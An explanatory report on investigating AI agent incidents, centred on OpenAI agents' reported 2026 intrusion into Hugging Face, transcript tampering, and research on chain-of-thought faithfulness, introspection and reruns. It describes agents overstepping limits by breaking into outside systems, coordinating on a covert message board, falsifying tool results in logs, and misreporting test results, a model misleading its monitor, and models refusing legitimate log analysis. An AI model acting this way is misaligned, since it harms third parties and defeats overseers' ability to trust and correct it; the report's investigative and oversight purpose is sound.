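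OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The agreed scope was seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded OpenAI's response and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text, but the investigators report that they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

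The investigators' first transcripts were a poor basis for conclusions. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the known steps in the intrusion. When the investigators traced messages on the board back to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address, 1,196 in all, which brought the total to about 1,300.

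The second selection was better because it used one simple rule that an outsider could understand and reapply. A search for known steps of an attack mostly returns what the searchers already know. The investigators found only in the fuller set that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts.

The investigators had to decide what to count in the copy of the message board, which had about 20 million entries. Of these, 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of those were fragments, because the agents split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries. After reassembly, there were about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files, so reporting "1.2 million messages" would exaggerate the traffic about seventeenfold. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and concluded that they were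 not intentional communication.

### Gaps and alterations in the records

The transcripts had gaps. When OpenAI's system reset an agent's machine, the most recent part of the transcript disappeared. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what these agents did after they found the message board. An unknown number of transcripts also ended too early.

The investigators found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. They believe the tampering was small in scale because every case they found was an obvious test, and they found nothing subtler or more extensive when they looked for it. If agents had managed to falsify large parts of a transcript, the investigators would also have expected to find some moderately severe cases. They acknowledge that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave no trace and that their search missed some known cases,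 so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

By contrast, OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts that the investigators received, but neither report makes clear whether they do. Until that is known, a reader should assume that the harness's record was not fully independent of the agent in about one transcript in fourteen.

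There is also some doubt about the message board's contents. Agents had administrator rights over the system that stored them by 19 July, and OpenAI copied them on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed, and they think it unlikely that anyone altered the copy in an important way. A hash of the board stored elsewhere each day would have let them check. OpenAI had preserved evidence more promptly when its responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory on 5 July. They took Artifactory offline and preserved its storage before bringing up a clean replacement.

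### Rebuilding missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators instead estimated them from the agents' activity. Agents often ran a command that printed the date, or received a web page with a current timestamp, which showed the time at that point in the transcript. For the actions in between, the investigators assumed that messages were evenly spaced in time.

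Suppose message 100 contains the time 14:00:00 and message 130 contains 14:06:00. The 30 steps took 360 seconds, an average of 12 seconds each, so the estimate for message 110 is 14:02:00. If one of the first ten steps was a command that took five minutes, the correct time is about 14:05:19, and the estimate is more than three minutes early.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from the known times around it and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. They note that these results make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times occur in clusters and the test gives little evidence about long stretches without any. They therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, half at points they had treated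 as known and half in between. The known times were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

Wijk and colleagues' times roughly agree with OpenAI's published table of events. They put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 UTC on 10 July (OpenAI gives 09:41), the first theft of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 the next day (04:38), and the first command run there at about 16:00 (16:07). The two accounts aren't fully independent, since the investigators relied on company timelines for some technical details of the attack.

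Errors of this size matter when a reviewer needs to know which of two agents acted first and the actions were a minute apart, but not when the reviewer only needs to know which day an attack began. The message board is better evidence of the order of actions, because an agent that quotes a message must have read it after another agent posted it.

### Tracing 100 messages

To find out how complete their set of transcripts was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search for the action that had written each one. It found the action for 93. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript had ended or a reset had erased that part. It found no author for one. (The categories in the published table add up to 101, so one message seems to appear twice.)

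The investigators conclude that their transcripts include the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity and record a bit over 90% of the activity itself. These are fair summaries of the sample results, 99 and 93 out of 100, but the sample is small. With one failure in 100, missing agents could have written as much as 4.7% of all messages at 95% confidence, so the data alone support only "at least 95%". For the second figure, the range is about 86% to 97%.

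This method is worth copying because it uses one record to measure the gaps in another. In the invented clean-up, a reviewer could sample 100 deletions from the database log and look for each in the harness log. Any missing from the harness log would be evidence of a session the harness didn't record, or of another user of the same account. The method can't find activity missing from both records. An agent that never posted to the board couldn't have been in the sample, and agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

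### How far to trust AI reviewers

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents for most of the reading. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimate that it consumed about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript. It searched the whole set twelve times for different kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages, and rated each passage it found from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest.

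The agents reviewing the transcripts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart. Another listed nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that the model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A general search for deception also missed the falsified tool results, which were found only through follow-up work and a dedicated search.

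Anthropic had a similar problem with its monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run. When it tested newer versions on the July incidents, they caught all but the Mythos 5 case, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from that run on its own, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A review could therefore include at least one pass in which the AI reader sees the actions and results without the agent's reasoning.

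GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, if the term applies to a model, because copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have detected a lie. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk, though that model might have had its own blind spots.

Even correct output can be too much for investigators to read. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of what some of the twelve searches found. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. Given a choice, a reviewer should run fewer searches and check more of each by hand.

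Before an incident, somebody should also arrange access to a model that will analyse attack logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyse the company's logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it thinks would usually have taken days. OpenAI's investigators had similar trouble until the company gave them model versions with fewer restrictions.

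### What each side's records established

Hugging Face's detailed reconstruction of the intrusion, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by noze, gives the daily totals, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July. According to the passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. The timeline therefore depends on records the attacker left behind and covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

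| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI and the outside investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Unknown when it disclosed the attack | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents? | Described as one autonomous agent system | About 700 |
| What were they working on? | Inferred from what they looked for | Known from their instructions |
| Did they alter public models or published software? | No evidence of it after checking its own systems | Not something their records could rule out |
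| When did it begin? | 9 July, in the recovered actions | Preparations from 8 July, and related behaviour since May |

Only Hugging Face could establish that its public models were intact. OpenAI could list the commands its agents had sent, but the list had gaps, so it couldn't rule out other actions on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could also describe how the attacker behaved. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who noticed that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

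Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. The outside investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, since many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution. The investigators had the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked, but they couldn't question the main model.

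Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have identified the attacker from its own logs alone. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two in response to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) discusses this exchange. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. These matching identifiers linked the two companies' records. Replacing credentials and server names with "removed" in the logs would have hidden the link.

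### From record to reader

In several of these cases, the delay before anyone understood an event's record was much longer than the event itself.

| Event | When somebody made the connection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party, January | Anthropic assembles transcripts for METR, August | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three incidents found in July, April | Anthropic's review, 24 July | About three months |
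| OpenAI's agents take data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | OpenAI compares credentials with Hugging Face, 20 July | Nine days |
| The same theft | Hugging Face shuts the agents out, 13 July | Two days |

Reviewing logs sooner helps only if the reviewers act on what they find. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the behaviour continued through June. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. OpenAI reports that its responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

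On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They repaired Artifactory and restarted the cybersecurity tests two days later. At that point, the incident response leaders didn't realize that agents were communicating with one another, although the June responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. The agents built a new board on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

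A log of alerts could have helped here if each entry recorded who examined the alert, what they concluded and what would change their mind. The July responders would then have found the June conclusion when they searched for "Artifactory". Decisions not to act belong in the log as much as decisions to stop, because a second alert can show that the first decision was wrong.

OpenAI has since changed its default, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim rests on a test against a known case, and the report gives no false-alarm rate. If the monitor covered 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raised a serious alert for one in a thousand, staff would have 100 false alerts to check each day and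 would soon be under pressure to dismiss alerts without checking them properly.

### Writing down the limits

A review's final report should let a reader work out which conclusions might change if more records appeared. A general warning that the logs may be incomplete is not enough. Wijk and colleagues set a good standard by listing the missing records, estimating how much each gap matters and explaining how they got the estimate. They also disclose that some of their judgment calls in drafting the report were influenced by how it might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in future.

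For the invented clean-up, the statement might read as follows:

> We examined all 212 sessions that used the account agent_rw between 1 September and 9 October. We matched 97 of 100 randomly chosen deletions in the database log to a session. The other three came from a script that does not write to the harness log, and we have not reviewed that script's other activity. Times in the harness log are accurate to about one second. We did not examine why the agent reported that its tests had passed.

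A customer whose account disappeared in August can see from this that the review doesn't cover their case, and the company's engineers that the script needs a separate review.

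## What recorded reasoning shows about internal processing

The review of the invented clean-up did not examine why the agent reported that its tests had passed. A reviewer investigating this can read the transcript, which may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer or action. At best, the transcript contains every word that went into the model and every word that came out, but not the computation in between.

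To produce a token (a word or part of a word), a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The log keeps only the chosen token.

Suppose the invented agent runs on a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. The log message "1,204 duplicates removed, all tests pass" is about 40 characters, or ten tokens, so producing it took more than a trillion operations.

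A session log could store the intermediate numbers that each layer of the model passes on. If the model has 80 layers and each passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers, this takes 1.3 megabytes per token. A session of 100,000 tokens would take 131 gigabytes, compared with 400 kilobytes for its text. A provider that still has the same version of the model can also recompute the numbers from the exact input. But the numbers have no labels showing what they represent, such as a failed test.

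### A log with named internal states

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used data from the system to reconstruct what it had computed about her.

| Seconds before impact | Logged classification | Logged path prediction |
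|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

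Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as something that had just appeared. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an emergency and then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after a reclassification.

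The investigators could explain the faulty predictions because engineers had built "classification" and "path prediction" into the system as separate quantities, with written rules for how one affected the other. This let them trace a log entry to a rule and the rule to the car's behaviour. Language models have no equivalent built in by engineers, such as a "test result" variable that the model must read before reporting on the tests.

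Even in this log, the timeline gives the label "bicycle" but not what in the sensor data led the software to assign it instead of "other". The internal states also did not establish who or what was to blame. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

### The sum of 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and mapped which features influenced which. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other found only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending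 in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the traced computation contained no such steps. The explanation probably differed from the computation because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, while training shaped its method of adding without anyone describing that method to it. A model can therefore give a false explanation of this kind without any intention to deceive.

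The tracing method captures only part of what happens in the model, so it can't rule out another route that nobody has found. The session's text wouldn't help find one. Other models do the same sums by other methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by a method similar to turning a clock hand. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving nine steps on from 6 lands on 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. A log that reads "36 + 59 = 95" is compatible with the school method, Haiku's two routes and the clock method.

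### Before, after and in summary

Haiku gave its account of the sum after answering. A log may also contain reasoning that the model wrote before it acted, or the provider's summary of that reasoning. In some logs, all of this appears under one heading, although only some of these texts could have affected the action.

| Text | When it appears | Could it have influenced the action? |
|---|---|---|
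| Reasoning before an action | Before the tool call or answer | Yes, since the model takes it in as it produces the action |
| Explanation after an action | In reply to a later question | No |
| Provider's summary | After the reasoning, which it condenses | No, though the original text could have |

An explanation given afterwards may still be right. If the invented agent were asked why it had reported a pass and answered "I overlooked the error in event 7", that might be true. But a person with the log could have written the same sentence, so the answer adds little to the log. An explanation from a later session that has only the agent's notes is even less reliable. That session has no access to the earlier computation, so it can only guess from the notes.

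Reasoning written before an action may or may not have influenced it. The researchers who studied Haiku's addition also asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, which it can't work out directly, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to 4. Internally, it had started from the 4, divided by five and presented the resulting 0.8 as the value of the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that one. On a problem the model could do, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the computation the researchers traced inside the model, and a wrong suggestion didn't change the result. In both cases the transcript would show a calculation followed by an answer.

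A provider's summary of a model's reasoning may omit the only useful line, so a statement's absence from the summary is no evidence that the model never wrote it. Saving only the final answers loses even more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested reasoning models on questions that came with a hint and examined cases in which the hint had changed the answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. Answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, which could explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a log without the reasoning, which many systems discard, would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

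### Measuring faithfulness with hints

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what caused the output. Nobody can measure it by reading the reasoning alone, because unfaithful reasoning can be fluent and logically sound. Researchers therefore introduce a known cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but the models did not mention the features in their written reasoning. Those models wrote out steps because a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which might have made their written reasoning more faithful.

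In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. In another test, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

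Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including several released between late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects and graduate-level science. The 41,832 runs come to seven per question for each model, which fits one run without a hint and one with each of the six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. Young then used a set of text patterns and three AI judges to determine whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint.

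The rates at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that called for consistency (35.5%) or played on sycophancy (53.9%), the tendency to agree with the user. The developer and the training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

These rates determine how much a reader can conclude from reasoning that doesn't mention a suspected influence. Suppose a hint changes 29% of answers, the model acknowledges a share a of those influences, and it never claims an influence that wasn't there. If the reasoning is silent, the probability that the hint changed the answer is

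0.29(1 − a) / (0.29(1 − a) + 0.71)

When a model that acknowledges 25% of influences doesn't mention a particular one, the chance that the influence was present is still 23%, so reading the reasoning has barely changed the reader's estimate. For a model that acknowledges 90%, the chance is 4%. For both models, an acknowledgement is much stronger evidence than silence.

Published rates should be used in this formula with care. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on sycophancy hints two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06). The rate for one kind of influence is also a poor guide to the rate for another. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.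 Young's sample contains only open-weight models, so it provides no rates for closed ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Planted hints are artificial, so they may exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason did better on this test than others but were not entirely faithful.

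### Tasks that can't be done silently

Multiple-choice questions with hints may be close to the worst case for recorded reasoning, and they differ from much of what agents do. The hint supplies the answer, so the model can give it without carrying out any of the steps it writes down.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take while producing one token. If a program updates a number 500 times, each value depending on the one before, a model with 80 layers can't trace it within a single token unless it has learned a shortcut. But it can write down an intermediate value, read it back as input and continue from there. Part of the computation is then in the text, so a log of the text records that part. Korbak and others made this argument in a 2025 paper that described the chance to monitor such reasoning as new and fragile.

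One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect of the text on the answer varied a good deal from task to task. A single faithfulness score for a model hides that variation, since the same model may rely on its written steps when debugging a program but not when answering a geography question.

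Recorded reasoning can also help a reviewer without being a perfect account of the computation. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a reader can detect a behaviour, such as an attempt to cheat, from the text. As Young describes the case for this weaker standard, reasoning is useful if it correlates with behaviour that matters for safety, even if it does not mirror the internal process. METR made the same claim in the title of a 2025 post, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), that such reasoning may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". Meek and colleagues found the reverse can happen too, with models that appear faithful but are hard to monitor because they leave important factors out of their reasoning.

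An attack like the one on Hugging Face takes days and involves hundreds of agents, so it needs written plans. The reasoning recorded during that attack gave outside investigators useful evidence of motive, but the reasoning in the Mythos 5 run misled Anthropic's monitor.

Recorded reasoning may also become less useful over time. A more capable model can do more within each token, so it may not need to write out steps that an earlier version did. The reward experiment described above suggests that some training separates behaviour from stated reasoning, and Roger and Greenblatt have shown that a model can hide information in a chain of thought that looks ordinary to a human reader. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that tests of an older version of a model still apply to a newer one.

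### Asking a model about its own state

Even complete and honest reasoning could describe only what the model has access to. Whether a model has any access to its internal state is hard to test by conversation, because it can imitate the many people who describe their thoughts in its training texts.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by changing the internal state and asking the model whether it noticed. Lindsey works at Anthropic and ran the experiments on Claude models up to Opus 4.1. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations (its internal numbers) on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

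```
v(dust)         = activations(dust) - average activations(other words)
new activations = activations + 2 × v(dust)
```

He then added the pattern while the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported a thought and correctly identified it. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output.

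At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, though by the earlier rule for clean samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't simply make the model say yes. They didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions where the normal answer was no.

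In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. The injection had plainly changed its answer, and its report about itself was wrong. The experiments also prepared the model for the injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. A reviewer who asks an agent whether anything odd affected its work is in roughly the same position, so a "no" would be very weak evidence that nothing did.

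In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. If he had also injected the model's internal pattern for bread at an earlier point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and invent a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which is evidence that an explanation after the fact can draw on information missing from the transcript. The experiment is also evidence that such an explanation can be confidently wrong, since the model had never chosen to say "bread".

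### Noticing something odd

A less impressive interpretation of the injection results is that a model might detect something unusual without detecting that anyone has changed its internal state. In Lindsey's trials, the unusual state and the intervention always occurred together.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether four open-weight models could tell a concept injected into their activations from one that the prompt alone pushed them towards. The models often classified the prompt-only trials as injections, even when told explicitly to distinguish the two. This suggests that they were reporting that something was odd, not specifically that their activations had been changed. The researchers did not have access to Anthropic's internal models, so the result may not hold for Claude.

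They also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. In one, the labels reflected whether a model relied on a fact it had learned (the capital of France is Paris) or on a contradicting statement in its prompt (Rome). Gemma 3-27B predicted its labels with 48% accuracy on one measure and 42% on another. A simple classifier that received only the initial codes for two words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%. The model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it accessed its internal state, because the words alone are enough to do at least as well.

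Singh and colleagues set a high standard for introspection, asking for evidence that the model forms a representation about its own representations. They point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could pass an injection test without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Lindsey concedes that his experiments don't directly demonstrate such a representation. The standard for a log can be lower, because a model that reliably flagged disturbed processing would be useful even without such a representation. A model that misses 80% of disturbances, or confuses them with strange prompts, would be of little use.

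An AI's report that something went wrong seems to deserve more trust than its account of what went wrong. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on large open models and found that the models could often detect an anomaly but not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came earlier in the response than correct ones. In the same way, an agent that reports "something went wrong in that step, probably a network timeout" may be right that something went wrong but only guessing at the cause.

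The results of such tests also depend on the question asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model in its prompt that half the trials will contain an injected thought, and uses software to judge whether the model detects the thought separately from whether it identifies it. People who question an agent after an accident rarely do either. They usually ask what went wrong, which assumes that the agent knows.

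### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues proposed a way to see some of what a model could report without asking it. The method, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, rests on a simple question: if the numbers at some point inside the model changed slightly, which words would become more likely, now or later in the text? They averaged the answer over about a thousand texts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies and not one particular sentence. For each layer ℓ this gives a matrix

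J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and t′ is that position or any later one. Multiplying the model's numbers by J and converting the result to word scores produces a short list of words the model is disposed to say. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. In other examples, it showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading, or had internally flagged search results as a planted instruction. During some safety evaluations, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional", although the output contained no statement that the model was treating the situation as a test.

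The researchers found that complicated internal reasoning also depends heavily on these representations. When Anthropic blocked them, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted sessions, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. This supports the more optimistic view of self-reports, because it suggests that a model uses some of the same representations when it acts and when it talks about what it is doing.

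The same research shows that no self-report can cover all of a model's processing. The representations form a small part of the model's activity, and most of the rest, including much of its grammar and recall of simple facts, runs without them. Even a model trained to be perfectly honest could not describe that processing.

A log that included the lens's word lists for each step would be the closest thing yet to the named states in the Tempe data. The resemblance is limited because Uber's engineers defined "bicycle" and wrote the rules that used it, whereas "fake" in a word list is an estimate of what the model tends to output from that state. The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. It also requires access to the model's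 internals, so the customer of a closed model would have to ask the provider.

### Why the agent said the tests had passed

In the invented session, the input to the fourth model call contained the error from the test command, and the output was "all tests pass". If the harness also saved the reasoning from that call, that reasoning might contain any of the following.

| Invented reasoning before the final message | Explanation it favours | What remains open |
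|---|---|---|
| "The test command failed to start. Next, write the summary." | The model registered the error | Whether it lost track of the error or knowingly misreported it |
| "The test output lists no failures, so the tests pass." | The model misread the error | Whether this was the real basis for the report |
| "The tests didn't run, but the user wants to hear that they passed." | The model knowingly misreported | Whether some other influence went unmentioned |
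| Nothing about the tests | None | All of these explanations |

In the first row, the agent restates the error in its own words, which can show that it took in the failure. The contradiction comes one step later, and no text exists for that step. Two explanations would fit the same transcript. The error may have had little influence by the time the model wrote its summary, so the model produced the sentence that usually ends such summaries. Or the error may have influenced the output, and the model reported a pass because training had rewarded reports of success.

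The third row would be strong evidence of a knowing misreport. Such an admission is hard to explain as text unrelated to what the agent did, and the hint experiments suggest that models omit influences far more often than they invent ones that make them look bad. But those experiments mean that the lack of an admission in the first row doesn't rule out a knowing misreport.

The provider could run the lens over the final message. If the word "failed" ranked high just before the model produced "pass", the information was still available, and it is less likely that the model had simply lost track of the error. If "failed" did not rank high, the model might have lost track of the error or held it in a form that the lens doesn't detect. Neither result would establish intent. From the text alone, the reviewer can write that the model received the error, restated it and then reported the opposite,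 but should record the reason as unknown.

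## Rerunning a recorded session to test an explanation

A reviewer who has recorded the reason as unknown can still run an experiment. The harness gives the model the same input again, perhaps with one thing changed, and the reviewer sees whether the model makes the false report again. The rerun can repeat the original run exactly, to check that the record is complete and genuine, or it can be a batch of fresh attempts, to find out how often the model behaves this way.

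### What to keep

| Item | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| The input as tokens | Software can split the same text into tokens in several ways, and adds markers between messages that a saved text may lack |
| The model's weights, or a fixed version at the provider | A general model name may point to a newer version next month |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | They change how often the model produces an unlikely token |
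| Random seed | It determines the random choices, so nobody can repeat them without it |
| Tool results | Running the test command again today might give a different error |
| A snapshot of the environment | A rerun may take an action that the original didn't |

The example record for the deletion has the model's version, the temperature and pointers to the stored input, which is enough to make fresh attempts at that step. An exact repeat would also require the seed and the tokens.

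Recorded tool results are valid only until the model does something new. If the agent in a rerun matches customers by name instead of email address, the recorded reply "1204 rows deleted" no longer applies. The reviewer can stop there, run the new statement on a restored copy of the table, or have another model make up a plausible result. Anthropic used made-up results for the longer reruns in its investigation of the 2026 break-ins, and warns that such results may lead to unrepresentative behaviour. The agent in a rerun must never have the password to the live database, because it could delete more customer records.

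When a provider retires a hosted model, its customers can no longer rerun their sessions, however good their logs are. The provider may still have the weights, but customers can't run them. A newer model is a poor substitute. In a simulated version of the exercise that led Claude Mythos 5 to attack real systems, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two later models. Someone who tested only the later models would have badly underestimated the tendency. A customer with an unexplained incident should therefore rerun the session before the model is retired.

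### Same input, different output

A model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score and chance should play no part. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, all with the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

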